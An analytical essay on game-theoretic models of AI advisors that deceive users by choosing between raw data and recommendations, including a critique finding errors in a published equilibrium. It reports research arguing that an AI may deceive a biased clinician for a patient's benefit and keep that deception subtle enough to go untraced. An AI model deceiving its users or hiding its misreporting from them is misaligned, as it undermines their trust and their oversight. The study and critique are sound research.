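# Signalling-game models of AI advisors that choose between raw data and recommendations

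## What is the game, and what could a choice of format reveal?

A signalling game models communication between two players, one of whom knows something the other does not. The informed player sends a message, and the uninformed player concludes what she can from it and then acts. Economists developed these models in the 1970s and 1980s to explain how an employer might infer a worker's ability from a degree, or how a buyer might infer a used car's quality from the length of its warranty. Researchers now use them to study AI systems that advise people, with the Advisor as the informed player and the User as the uninformed player.

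Suppose a hospital's AI system reads the blood tests and scans of patients who may have appendicitis. It can send the surgeon on duty either a data-only message, which contains just the test results, or a recommendation, which adds advice such as "operate" to the results. The surgeon can rely on what she sees or order an independent review, which takes time. She does not know whether the advisor is truthful or deceptive, but if the two types choose formats differently, she can learn something about which one she is dealing with from the format it chose. Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, pose the question as this same choice between data alone and data plus a recommendation.

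### Types, messages and Bayes' rule

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the standard version. A chance move, called Nature, determines the advisor's type, which only the advisor learns. The advisor then sends a message. After seeing it, the user updates her belief about the type and takes an action. Both players then receive payoffs, which may depend on the type, the message and the action.

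The advisor in the hospital game is one of two types, truthful or deceptive. (A fuller model would also include the advisor's private knowledge of the patient.) The surgeon's prior, p, is the probability she assigns to the advisor being truthful before any message arrives. In this example, p is 0.7.

Models differ in what makes a type truthful. In some, the truthful advisor is what Sobel calls a "behavioral type", a player who can only follow one given strategy. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an AI agent that reports high or low confidence in a task before a user decides whether to delegate it. The honest agent always reports its true confidence, while the strategic agent reports whatever brings in the most fees over time. Other models give both types goals and let both choose their strategies.

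Now suppose the surgeon knows, from long experience with such systems, that truthful advisors recommend in 40% of cases and deceptive ones in 80%. The word "operate" appears on her screen. Bayes' rule divides the probability of getting this message from a truthful advisor by the probability of getting it at all:

P(truthful | recommendation) = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.54

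If the screen had shown only data, the same calculation would have given 0.42 / 0.48, or 0.875. So even before looking at any blood values, the surgeon would see the advisor as fairly safe after the data-only format but little better than a coin toss after the other.

How far a recommendation moves the surgeon's belief from her prior depends on the ratio between the two types' frequencies. If both types recommended in 40% of cases, her belief would stay at 0.7. Her two updated beliefs, weighted by how often each message arrives, must average to the prior (0.52 × 0.54 + 0.48 × 0.875 ≈ 0.7), so if a recommendation lowers her trust in an advisor, bare data must raise it.

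The surgeon's decision depends on her payoffs as well as her belief about the advisor. In this example, her payoff is 2 for relying on a truthful advisor, −3 for relying on a deceptive one, and 0 for a review. She therefore relies on the advisor whenever she thinks the probability that it is truthful is at least 0.6. With the numbers above, she relies on bare data and sends every recommendation for review.

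### Equilibrium

The figures of 40% and 80% were arbitrary, and an advisor free to choose its messages might not stick to them. Suppose either type gains 2 points when the surgeon relies on it and 1 point for using the format it prefers. The truthful type prefers to recommend, because its developers rewarded it for committing to advice. The deceptive type prefers to send only data, because the hospital audits recommendations against outcomes.

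| Advisor's payoff | Surgeon relies | Surgeon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful type, recommendation | 3 | 1 |
| Truthful type, data only | 2 | 0 |
| Deceptive type, recommendation | 2 | 0 |
| Deceptive type, data only | 3 | 1 |

If the surgeon relies on data and reviews recommendations, the deceptive type gets 0 from recommending and 3 from sending only data, so it stops recommending. The truthful type also stops, because it would get 1 from recommending and 2 from sending only data. Once neither type recommends, the surgeon's figure of 0.54 no longer applies.

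In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, neither the advisor nor the user has a reason to adjust further in this way. Wolitzky's *Lecture 3* (2024) defines it by three conditions. Each type sends its best available message, given how the user responds. After a message that some type sends, the user takes the action that is best for her given the belief that Bayes' rule produces. After a message that no type sends, her action must still be best for her under some belief.

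With the payoffs in the table, there is an equilibrium of this kind, called a pooling equilibrium, in which both types send data only. The surgeon learns nothing about the type from the message, so her belief stays at 0.7 and she relies.

In a separating equilibrium, each type of advisor sends a different message, so the message reveals the type. The hospital game separates if the surgeon's reliance is worth only half a point to the advisor instead of 2 points, because half a point is too little to make either type give up its preferred format. Truthful advisors then send recommendations and deceptive ones send data, so the surgeon can infer the advisor's type from the format.

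Partially separating equilibria lie between these extremes. With reliance back at 2 points and the prior lowered to 0.4, pooling on recommendations fails, because the surgeon would review them all and the deceptive type would do better with bare data. In the new equilibrium, the truthful type always recommends, while the deceptive type recommends four times in nine and otherwise sends only data. After a recommendation, the surgeon's belief is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 4/9) = 0.6, exactly her threshold, so she is willing to rely on recommendations half the time. If she does so, the deceptive type expects 1 point from either message and has no reason to change its mix. A recommendation only raises her trust from 0.4 to 0.6, but she can be certain that an advisor that sends bare data is deceptive, since the truthful type never does.

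### Beliefs about messages nobody sends

In the equilibrium at a prior of 0.7 where both types send data only, the truthful type gets 2. It would get 3 if it recommended and the surgeon relied on the recommendation, but it doesn't recommend because of how she would react. She never receives a recommendation in this equilibrium, so applying Bayes' rule to one would mean dividing zero by zero. The definition of equilibrium therefore allows her to believe anything about an advisor that recommends, including that it is deceptive. If she believes that, she would review, and the truthful type would get only 1 by recommending.

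An off-path belief is a belief about a message that no type sends. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, say that a receiver like this surgeon "threatens with beliefs". If she distrusts bare data instead, both types recommending is also an equilibrium, so the same hospital, with the same payoffs, can settle on either format. Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, traced the large number of equilibria in such games to this freedom in off-path beliefs, and proposed rules, known as refinements, that limit it.

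Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion compares each type's equilibrium payoff with the most it could get by sending the unexpected message. If a type could not gain however the user responded, the user should rule that type out. When both types send only data, the deceptive type gets 3 and could get at most 2 by recommending, while the truthful type gets 2 and could get 3. The surgeon should therefore conclude that an unexpected recommendation comes from a truthful advisor and rely on it. The truthful type would then switch to recommending, so the equilibrium fails the test. The equilibrium in which both types recommend passes because only the deceptive type could gain by switching to bare data, which makes it reasonable to distrust bare data. The game has the same structure as Cho and Kreps's best-known example, in which a strong or weak character chooses beer or quiche for breakfast in front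 of a possible attacker. Wolitzky explains that the criterion keeps the equilibrium in which both types have beer and discards the one in which both have quiche.

D1 is a stricter rule for cases where more than one type might gain from a surprise move. It compares how favourable the user's response would have to be for each type to gain, and attributes the move entirely to the type that could gain from a less favourable response. Suppose bare data earns neither type a bonus, while recommending earns the truthful type an extra 1 point and the deceptive type an extra 0.2. In a pool on data, both types get 2. Either could do better by recommending if the surgeon were sure to rely, so the intuitive criterion excludes neither type. But the truthful type gains if the chance of her relying exceeds one half, while the deceptive type gains only if it exceeds nine tenths. D1 therefore attributes the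 recommendation to the truthful type, and the pool on data fails.

Sobel credits D1 to Cho and Kreps, while Wolitzky presents it under the names of Banks and Sobel. *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (Banks and Sobel, 1987) proposes a weaker concept, divine equilibrium. It requires only that the odds on the type with more to gain do not fall below the prior odds, so the deceptive type's probability need not fall to zero. That is enough in the example just given, since a belief of 0.7 or more exceeds the surgeon's threshold of 0.6.

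Both rules have critics. Kreps and Sobel report the complaint that these arguments take each type's equilibrium payoff as guaranteed, which is odd if the equilibrium itself is in doubt. Another objection concerns the intuitive criterion, which Wolitzky interprets as an implicit speech. In the hospital, the advisor would say roughly, "I am recommending, and you should take me for truthful, because a deceptive advisor would have no reason to do this." The objection, which Wolitzky calls the Stiglitz critique, is that if players can make such speeches, the model should include them. This has some force for a language model, which can print that speech on the surgeon's screen whatever its type. Sobel adds that in the standard games the outcome D1 selects depends on which types are possible but not on how common they are, so an extremely rare bad type distorts behaviour as much as a common one.

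Still, the prediction for the beer-and-quiche game does not depend only on the argument from speeches. Wolitzky works through a 2021 model by Denti in which the receiver incurs a cost to observe the signal. As that cost approaches zero, the weak type almost always chooses beer, much as the intuitive criterion predicts. The problem of what to believe after a zero-probability message disappears if the truthful advisor is mechanical and sends both formats at fixed rates, because every message then has a positive probability and Bayes' rule applies to all of them.

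### Dominant, or merely common

The claim that recommending is a dominant strategy means that it is best for the advisor however the user responds. The claim that advisors mostly recommend in equilibrium sounds similar but needs different evidence.

In the hospital game with a prior of 0.7, both types of advisor always recommend in the equilibrium that passes the intuitive criterion. But recommending is not a dominant strategy for either type, since both would do better to send data to a surgeon who relied on data and reviewed recommendations. They recommend because of what the surgeon would infer if she received data. If the prior is lowered to 0.4, the share of recommendations drops to two thirds, even though the advisor's payoffs are unchanged.

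Recommending can also be dominant but infrequent. When reliance is worth only half a point, recommending is dominant for the truthful type, because it earns at least 1 and sending data earns at most 0.5. But if only a fifth of advisors are truthful, only a fifth of the messages are recommendations. A log of what advisors send therefore cannot establish dominance, which requires comparing payoffs, including those under responses the user never makes. The preference for recommending that Swaminathan and Danks describe supports only a claim about how often advisors recommend.

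### Cheap talk and data the surgeon can check

The refinements could narrow down the equilibria because each format carried its own payoff. Without those payoffs, the choice of format becomes cheap talk: messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff and that nobody can check. Both types then care only about whether the surgeon relies on them. Sobel shows that when every type ranks the user's actions in the same order, the user takes only one action in equilibrium. If one format made the surgeon more likely to rely on the advisor, both types would send it. Refinements can't change this, because any cheap-talk outcome can also arise from an equilibrium in which types send every message some of the time, which leaves no off-path beliefs to restrict. Cheap talk can carry information when different types want different actions from the user.

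*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues for modelling language-model advice as a signalling game rather than as Bayesian persuasion, the main alternative. Bayesian persuasion assumes that the sender commits to a policy for its messages before it sees the facts, but language models usually answer after seeing the input and cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders could verify.

By contrast, test results are verifiable data, which the advisor can withhold but cannot forge. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove by playing that she plays at least that well, but she cannot prove she plays no better, since the audience may suspect her of holding back. In these models, the truth limits which messages the advisor can send, and under some conditions advisors disclose everything. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*,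 include both cases in one model by adding a detector meant to raise an alarm when the sender misreports. If the alarms are random, the game is cheap talk, and if the detector is perfect, it is verifiable disclosure.

A recommendation in the hospital mixes the two. The surgeon can call the laboratory to confirm a white-cell count, but she cannot confirm a recommendation to operate before she has operated. She may also find it hard to confirm that the screen shows every result, and in that respect she is like the pianist's audience.

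### What "deceptive" can mean

So far, a deceptive advisor has meant one that the surgeon would be wrong to rely on. Such an advisor can deceive in several ways. The AI lies if it displays "operate" when its own assessment is that surgery would not help the patient. It withholds if it leaves a normal ultrasound off the screen. It misleads by selection if it has twelve results and shows only the three that point towards surgery, all of them accurate. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes Ellin as drawing a similar distinction between a lie, which is a statement the speaker believes to be false, and deception, which includes true but misleading statements and deliberate silence that leads someone to a false conclusion.

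The formats allow different kinds of deception. An AI advisor that sends a surgeon only raw data gives no advice, so it cannot give dishonest advice, but it can still deceive her by omitting data or by selecting which data to show. Treating raw data as the honest format therefore protects her against only one of these three kinds of deception.

Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying, deception and damage by what each requires. Lying requires only that messages have accepted meanings, deception requires a model of how the audience interprets them, and damage requires looking at the consequences. A lie may therefore fail to deceive, and an advisor can deceive without lying. For example, in the partially separating equilibrium above, the deceptive type raises the surgeon's belief that it is truthful from 0.4 to 0.6 by making a recommendation, even though its data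 may be accurate and its advice sound for that patient.

Some authors go further and apply the word to the equilibrium as a whole. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) describes pooling as deceptive behaviour because the sender's messages do not convey its type. That description fits the paper's case, a network defender who disguises decoy computers as real ones, but it fits the hospital badly, because a truthful advisor in a pool would count as deceptive for doing what it would have done anyway.

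It is also debatable whether a user who knows the equilibrium can be deceived at all. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses this question for a predator that copies the mating flashes of its prey, once the prey has learned to allow for the risk. It quotes Don Fallis and Peter J. Lewis, who argue that such a signal is not really deceptive. The surgeon's 0.6 is likewise correct on average over all the recommendations she receives, but it is too high every time the advisor is deceptive. Those are the cases that matter to the patient, so it seems reasonable to still call the recommendation deceptive in them.

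An advisor can also deceive for someone else's benefit. Swaminathan and Danks imagine a doctor who enjoys interesting surgery and so tends to judge patients sicker than they are. An AI that learns from diagnostic accuracy would learn to report such patients as less sick, to offset the doctor's habit. It misreports in the patient's interest, whereas the strategic agent that Arghal and colleagues describe misreports for fees. A surgeon who detected either kind of misreporting would have grounds for distrust, but only the fee-seeking agent stands to gain if she relies on it when it is likely to fail.

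## Does the published example show that AI advisors prefer to recommend?

Swaminathan and Danks's example does not support their conclusion that truthful and deceptive AI systems both mostly recommend. In their solution, the truthful type recommends more than 99 times in 100 and the deceptive type about three times in four, but this requires the user to do something with a probability greater than 1. A correct solution with the same payoffs favours an outcome in which both types send only data.

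The paper first appeared in April as *Bias Mitigation via Compensation* (2024). Swaminathan and Danks had given it its present title by October, and they presented it at a workshop on pluralistic alignment at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Swaminathan's master's thesis, *Bias Mitigation via Compensation in Multi-agent Systems* (Swaminathan, 2024), covers the same game and includes definitions and intermediate steps that the paper leaves out.

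### Compensation

The game is part of an argument about compensation, in which an AI adjusts what it tells a person to offset that person's bias, so that the two reach a better decision together. Swaminathan and Danks (2023), in *When Can My AI Lie?*, had already argued for compensation when the user's decision affects someone else. The thesis contrasts compensation, which leaves the decision to the user, with two more familiar remedies. An AI can prompt the user to reconsider, but biased users often ignore prompts. It can also correct the final decision itself, but then the user learns nothing.

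In the thesis's worked example, a clinician always prescribes too little treatment. The AI can understate the patient's symptoms, leave the record alone or exaggerate the symptoms. It earns 2 points if its adjustment gets the patient the right treatment, loses 1 if the adjustment fails, and gets 0 for leaving the record alone. If it exaggerates with probability s and splits the remaining probability equally between the other two options, its expected reward is

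2s − (1 − s)/2 = 2.5s − 0.5

This rises with s, so an AI that keeps adjusting its behaviour towards higher reward ends up exaggerating almost every time. The result is unsurprising because exaggeration is the only option with a positive reward, but it shows that the AI can learn to deceive without being programmed to.

The thesis calls this deception because the AI systematically causes false beliefs, even though it does so to help the human and the AI succeed together. It also argues that a developer may allow such deception under five conditions. There must be sound evidence that the user's bias harms the person affected, and a justified belief that a reasonable person in that position would consent if told in advance. The deception must have a realistic chance of working, go no further than necessary, and come with active efforts to limit its bad effects. These conditions consider whether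 the patient would consent, but they don't require consent from the doctor, who is the one being deceived.

Swaminathan and Danks simulated two agents to see whether compensation would emerge through learning. Agent A has a private number and sends a number to Agent B, which replies with a number. Both gain a point if A's private number and B's reply add up to 10, and lose a point otherwise. In one condition, both agents keep learning. In the other, B stops learning after the first fifth of the rounds, to imitate anchoring, the habit of leaning too heavily on early information. The pairs succeeded 97.18% of the time when B kept learning and 77.66% of the time when it stopped early, although Swaminathan found no significant difference over the last 1,000 rounds. In the thesis, A's message matched its private number in 87.79% of cases when B kept learning and 79.64% when it stopped early.

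A mismatch in this simulation need not mislead anyone, because the agents want the same thing and the numbers A sends mean only what B has learned to do with them. If B has learned to answer 7 with 4, then A should send 7 when its private number is 6, and B will give the correct reply. Sobel proves more generally that if the players in any cheap-talk equilibrium swap the messages around and the receiver adjusts her replies to match, the result is still an equilibrium. The lower match rate, which Swaminathan treats as a sign that A was compensating, may therefore show only that A had learned B's code. The simulation also has no truthful or deceptive types and no choice between data and recommendations, so the claim about recommending rests entirely on the signalling game.

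### The payoffs

In that game, each type of advisor can send unfiltered data (A1) or offer recommendations and advice (A2), and the user then chooses between two responses, R1 and R2. The paper's text does not define these responses. According to the thesis, the user considers the AI's recommendation under R1 and ignores it under R2. Since a data-only message contains no recommendation, the most natural reading, which the table uses, is that R1 means relying on whatever the advisor sent and R2 means not relying on it.

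| | Data only, user relies | Data only, user does not rely | Recommendation, user relies | Recommendation, user does not rely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful advisor's payoff | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Deceptive advisor's payoff | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| User's payoff if the advisor is truthful | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| User's payoff if the advisor is deceptive | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The prior is 0.6, so the user starts out thinking that the advisor is somewhat more likely to be truthful than deceptive.

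According to the thesis, these payoffs reflect the authors' own preferences rather than measurements, with higher rewards for desirable outcomes such as honesty and users following the AI's recommendations. But in the table, both types get less when the user follows their recommendation (0.6 for the truthful type and 0.4 for the deceptive one) than when she ignores it (0.7 for both). Both types get their highest payoff in the table when they send raw data and the user relies on it.

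The thesis also describes the AI as deciding whether to be honest before it chooses a format. But chance sets the type in a standard signalling game, and the thesis takes the 0.6 as given when calculating the user's beliefs, so it makes sense to solve the game on that basis. If the advisor could choose its type, these payoffs would give it no reason to be deceptive, because the truthful type gets at least as high a payoff in every column.

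### The published solution

Swaminathan and Danks look for an equilibrium in which both types mix, which means that each sometimes sends data and sometimes recommends. A type will do this only if the two messages give it the same expected payoff. Let x be the probability that the user relies on data, and y the probability that she relies on a recommendation. For the truthful type, the two payoffs are equal when

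2x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.6y + 0.7(1 − y), which simplifies to 1.5x + 0.1y = 0.2

For the deceptive type, they are equal when

x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.4y + 0.7(1 − y), which simplifies to 0.8x + 0.3y = 0.5

Multiplying the truthful type's equation by 3 and subtracting the deceptive type's equation gives 3.7x = 0.1, so x = 1/37. Substituting this back gives y = 59/37.

The paper and the thesis both report these two values without comment. But y is the probability that the user relies on a recommendation she receives, so it cannot be 59/37, which is about 1.59.

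The user must be willing to mix as well. If r is her belief that an advisor that sends data is truthful, she is indifferent between relying and not relying when

2r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.4(1 − r), so r = 1/21

If q is her belief that an advisor that recommends is truthful, she is indifferent when

0.3q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.2q + 0.6(1 − q), so q = 2/3

The last step is to find how often each type must send data for Bayes' rule to produce exactly those beliefs. With a as the truthful type's probability of sending data and b as the deceptive type's, the conditions are

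0.6a / (0.6a + 0.4b) = 1/21, which simplifies to b = 30a

0.6(1 − a) / (0.6(1 − a) + 0.4(1 − b)) = 2/3, which simplifies to 8b − 6a = 2

The printed answer, a = 1/118 and b = 15/59, gives the published probabilities of recommending, 117/118 and 44/59. This answer also contains a small error. Substituting b = 30a into the last equation gives 234a = 2, so a = 1/117 and b = 10/39. The corrected probabilities of recommending would be 116/117 and 29/39, which differ from the published ones by a fraction of a percentage point.

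The value of y is a much more serious problem. The equations for x and y are correct, but their only solution gives y an impossible value, so the game has no equilibrium in which both types mix. The truthful type can be indifferent only if x is at most 2/15 (about 0.13), since y cannot be negative, and the deceptive type only if x is at least 1/4, since y cannot exceed 1. No value of x satisfies both conditions. Changing the prior would not help, because it does not appear in either equation.

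The thesis's reason for expecting a mixed equilibrium is that the types do not all send the same message and a message does not immediately reveal the type. This describes what such an equilibrium would look like but gives no reason to think this game has one. Proposition 1 in *Bias Mitigation via Compensation* has the same gap. Its proof states the conditions under which the players would be indifferent but does not show that any probabilities between 0 and 1 satisfy them. General existence theorems do not establish a mixed equilibrium either. Wolitzky notes that every signalling game has an equilibrium that passes a test even stricter than D1, but that result does not imply that the types must mix.

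Even a valid mixed equilibrium would have been weak evidence that advisors prefer to recommend, because a type that mixes is indifferent between its two messages. The published frequencies also do not depend on the advisor's payoffs. They come from the prior and the user's payoffs, since a and b only have to keep the user undecided. Doubling the advisor's reward for recommending would not change the equations for a and b.

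### The equilibria the game does have

The thesis analyses mixing without testing the alternatives. There are few enough to check them all, starting with the user's decision. If she relies on data, she gains 2 points when the advisor is truthful and loses only 0.1 when it is deceptive, so she relies on data whenever she thinks the chance that the advisor is truthful is above 1/21 (about 5%). If she relies on a recommendation, she gains 0.1 or loses 0.2, so she needs that chance to be above 2/3. Her prior of 0.6 lies between the two thresholds, so if a message gives her no information about the advisor's type, she will rely on data but not on a recommendation.

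Each type of advisor can always send data, always recommend, or mix, which makes nine combinations.

| Truthful type | Deceptive type | User's response | Is it an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data | Relies on data | Yes. The types get 2 and 1, and recommending would bring either of them at most 0.7. |
| Recommends | Recommends | Does not rely on recommendations | Yes, if she would also distrust data. Each type gets 0.7. |
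| Data | Recommends | Relies on data only | No. The deceptive type gets 0.7 and would get 1 by sending data. |
| Recommends | Data | Relies on recommendations only | No. The deceptive type gets 0.2 and would get 0.4 by recommending. |
| Mixes | Data | Relies on recommendations, and on data 1 time in 15 | No. The deceptive type gets about 0.25 and would get 0.4 by recommending. |
| Mixes | Recommends | Relies on data | No. The truthful type gets 2 from data and at most 0.7 from recommending, so it would not mix. |
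| Data | Mixes | Relies on data only | No. The deceptive type gets 1 from data and 0.7 from recommending, so it would not mix. |
| Recommends | Mixes | Does not rely on data | No. The deceptive type gets 0.2 from data and at least 0.4 from recommending, so it would not mix. |
| Mixes | Mixes | Would have to rely on 159% of recommendations | No. |

In the fifth combination, only the truthful type recommends, so the user relies on every recommendation and the truthful type gets 0.6 from recommending. It mixes only if it also gets 0.6 from data, which requires 0.5 + 1.5x = 0.6, so x = 1/15. The deceptive type then gets 0.2 + 0.8/15, or about 0.25, from data.

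Only the two pooling equilibria survive. In the one where both types always recommend, the user ignores every recommendation. That equilibrium could be cited to defend the published conclusion that the AI mostly recommends, but it gives little support to Swaminathan's interpretation that the AI does so to take a more active role and make the system more successful. Everyone is also worse off than when both types send data. Both types of advisor get 0.7 instead of 2 and 1, and the user's expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36 instead of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 1.32.

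The equilibrium depends on what the user would believe if she unexpectedly received bare data. If she were at all likely to rely on it, the truthful advisor would switch to sending it. The equilibrium therefore requires her to believe that an advisor that sends only data has at most a 1/21 chance of being truthful, down from 0.6 at the start. To believe this, she would have to think a deceptive advisor at least thirty times as likely as a truthful one to send bare data (b ≥ 30a).

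The intuitive criterion allows the user to believe this because both types could gain from switching. Recommending gives either type 0.7, while data that the user relies on gives the truthful type 2 and the deceptive type 1. D1 rules the belief out because the truthful type would gain more easily. If the user relies on data with probability x, the truthful type gets 0.5 + 1.5x by switching, which exceeds 0.7 when x is above 2/15. The deceptive type gets 0.2 + 0.8x, which exceeds 0.7 only when x is above 5/8. Any response that would tempt the deceptive type would therefore also tempt the truthful type, and some would tempt only the truthful type. Under D1, the user must then attribute unexpected data to the truthful type and rely on it, so the truthful type switches and the equilibrium fails.

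Banks and Sobel's weaker rule has the same effect because it keeps the user's belief at 0.6 or higher, far above 1/21. The equilibrium in which both types send data does not have this problem, since neither type could do better by recommending, no matter what the user believed.

With either of these refinements, the game predicts that advisors never recommend, the reverse of the published result. Someone who rejects both refinements has two opposite predictions and no way to choose between them. Neither prediction is evidence about real AI systems, because the outcome depends on hand-picked numbers, above all the 2 and the 1 that the advisors get when the user relies on their data.

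### What the game leaves out

Neither type of advisor in this game can lie, although one is called dishonest. Sobel formally defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning excludes the true state of the world. The user is uncertain only about the advisor's type, which *Bias Mitigation via Compensation* calls the state of the world, and neither message makes a claim about that type. The game also doesn't specify whether the patient is ill or whether a recommendation is to operate or to wait, so a recommendation can't be true or false.

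The deceptive type can still deceive the user about its own type. Sobel calls a message deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. When both types recommend, a user who receives a recommendation from a deceptive advisor believes with probability 0.6 that the advisor is truthful, whereas data would have reduced that probability to 1/21 or less. But the paper's examples concern deception about the patient, not about the advisor.

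In Swaminathan's commentary on the game, a deceptive AI might release only selected information, exaggerate symptoms in a patient's record, or send accurate data now to build trust that it can use later. The game itself has only one round, with no record to exaggerate and no information to select from. The user also has no bias for the advisor to compensate for, since she always chooses the response that is best for her given what she believes. The game therefore can't show when an AI would compensate for a user's bias, which is the subject of the paper.

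*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) shows that a model of advice can include a state of the world, a message with content and a predictable slant. It models the opposite behaviour, in which the AI shades its advice towards what the user is already inclined to do. Each user tries to match her action to an unknown true value. The AI receives a noisy signal of that value, knows which way the user leans, and sends her a number. If users correctly anticipate how sycophantic the AI is on average, the slant does not distort their choices on average. If the AI is more sycophantic than they expect, they mistake the extra agreement for evidence in favour of their own view.

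The same reasoning is a problem for compensation, because a doctor who expects an AI to exaggerate symptoms can discount the exaggeration and go back to prescribing too little. The thesis describes how this could escalate without the doctor tracing the problem to the AI. The AI deceives more, the doctor's decisions get worse, and the AI deceives more again, until it risks detection. Swaminathan expects a doctor who discovers what the AI is doing to stop listening to it, and therefore advises keeping the deception subtle enough that users can't trace it to the system. But perfect Bayesian equilibrium is an awkward tool for studying compensation, because it assumes that the user knows how each type of advisor behaves, and compensation depends on the user not knowing.

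## Under what conditions does recommending win, and when do the types separate?

An advisor is sure to recommend when its worst payoff from recommending is higher than its best payoff from sending only data. The types separate when the truthful advisor prefers one format and the deceptive advisor prefers the other, even though that choice reveals that it is deceptive. The published payoffs meet neither condition, but changing one or two of them is enough to produce either outcome.

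### The conditions in letters

In the table, capital letters are the truthful type's payoffs and lowercase letters are the deceptive type's. D stands for data only and R for a recommendation. A plus sign means the user relies on the message, and a minus sign means she does not. The published values are in brackets.

| | Data only, user relies | Data only, user does not rely | Recommendation, user relies | Recommendation, user does not rely |
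|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful type | D⁺ (2) | D⁻ (0.5) | R⁺ (0.6) | R⁻ (0.7) |
| Deceptive type | d⁺ (1) | d⁻ (0.2) | r⁺ (0.4) | r⁻ (0.7) |

For each format, let G be what the user gains by relying on a truthful advisor instead of ignoring it, and L what she loses by relying on a deceptive one. She relies on the advisor when she assigns a probability above L / (G + L) to it being truthful. With the published payoffs, this threshold is 1/21 for data and 2/3 for recommendations. If G and L are positive for both formats, she always relies on an advisor she knows to be truthful and ignores one she knows to be deceptive.

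Recommending is a dominant strategy for both types if

min(R⁺, R⁻) > max(D⁺, D⁻) and min(r⁺, r⁻) > max(d⁺, d⁻)

Both types then recommend in every equilibrium, whatever the user would infer about the advisor from raw data, so the prediction doesn't depend on a refinement. She learns nothing about the type from the format, so she follows recommendations only if the prior, p, exceeds her threshold for them.

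Dominance for the truthful type alone can be enough to produce this result. If truthful advisors never send bare data, the user will distrust any advisor that does, so a deceptive advisor would get only d⁻ by sending it. As long as d⁻ is less than both r⁺ and r⁻, the deceptive type recommends too. If recommending is dominant only for the deceptive type, the truthful type can still send data, and no deceptive advisor will imitate it.

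In a separating equilibrium where the truthful type sends data and the deceptive type recommends, the user relies on data and ignores recommendations. The truthful type must prefer trusted data to an ignored recommendation, and the deceptive type must prefer the reverse:

D⁺ ≥ R⁻ and r⁻ ≥ d⁺

In the mirror case, the truthful type recommends and the deceptive type hides behind data. The user follows recommendations and distrusts data, so the conditions are

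R⁺ ≥ D⁻ and d⁻ ≥ r⁺

In both cases, the published payoffs satisfy the truthful type's condition but not the deceptive type's, so the types fail to separate only because the deceptive type has an incentive to imitate the truthful one.

That incentive is hard to remove, because a deceptive advisor loses the user's trust if it separates. It will separate only if it gains more from using its preferred format than from being trusted in the other format. The published payoffs make separation easier than usual, since both types get more from a recommendation the user ignores than from one she follows.

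Some advisors may not care how the user responds. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models an AI consultant whose payoff depends on the facts and on its conversation with the user, but not on what the user does afterwards. For such an advisor, the plus and minus payoffs are equal (D⁺ = D⁻, and so on), so each type has a dominant choice of format. The types separate if their training has given them different dominant choices, and otherwise they pool.

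### Data that a deceptive advisor can exploit less

Suppose the deceptive type gets 0.6 instead of 1 when the user relies on its data, and everything else stays as published. The deceptive type now prefers giving a recommendation that the user ignores, worth 0.7, to giving data that the user relies on. The truthful type still prefers giving data that the user relies on, worth 2, so the types separate.

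Both types sending data is still an equilibrium, but only if the user would follow at least a third of any unexpected recommendations. If she followed fewer, the deceptive type would get more by recommending than the 0.6 it gets by sending data. She would follow a recommendation only if she thought the advisor had at least a 2/3 chance of being truthful. The intuitive criterion rules out that belief, because a truthful advisor already gets 2 and could get at most 0.7 by recommending, while a deceptive one could improve from 0.6 to 0.7. The user should therefore assume that an advisor that recommends is deceptive and ignore it, and the deceptive type then switches to recommending.

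The outcome in which both types recommend also fails the intuitive criterion. Each type gets 0.7, and only the truthful type could do better by sending data, so a user who unexpectedly receives data should rely on it. There are no partially separating equilibria here, so full separation is the only outcome that passes.

This holds for any prior below 2/3. Above that, the user would follow recommendations if both types sent them, and the deceptive type would get a payoff of only 0.4. It could then gain by switching to data, so the intuitive criterion no longer excludes it as a possible sender of data. D1 still rules out pooling on recommendations, because the truthful type would gain from switching if the user relied on data more than one time in 15, while the deceptive type would gain only if she relied on it more than half the time.

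A lower payoff from trusted data could represent data that the user can check. If a surgeon can phone the laboratory, a deceptive advisor has less scope to falsify the results and so gains less from her trust. A cut from 1 to 0.8 would change nothing, because the payoff has to fall below the 0.7 available from an ignored recommendation. A hospital that tightened its checks gradually might see no change in the formats advisors choose for a long time, and then see every deceptive advisor switch at once.

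The user's expected payoff rises from 1.32 in the original game to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.44, because she no longer relies on deceptive advisors.

### Users who get little from data

Now suppose trusted data is worth only 0.55 to the truthful type and 0.35 to the deceptive type. The truthful type gets at least 0.6 from recommending and at most 0.55 from data, while the deceptive type gets at least 0.4 from recommending and at most 0.35 from data. Recommending is therefore dominant for both types.

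Recommendations do not always influence the user. Here the prior of 0.6 is below her threshold of 2/3, so she ignores all of them, and her expected payoff is 0.36. If the prior were 0.7, she would follow them all, even though the advisors would send the same messages.

The cut to the deceptive type's payoff matters more. If only the truthful type's payoff fell to 0.55, both types would still recommend, because sending bare data would mark an advisor as deceptive. If only the deceptive type's payoff fell to 0.35, the types would separate, with the truthful type sending data.

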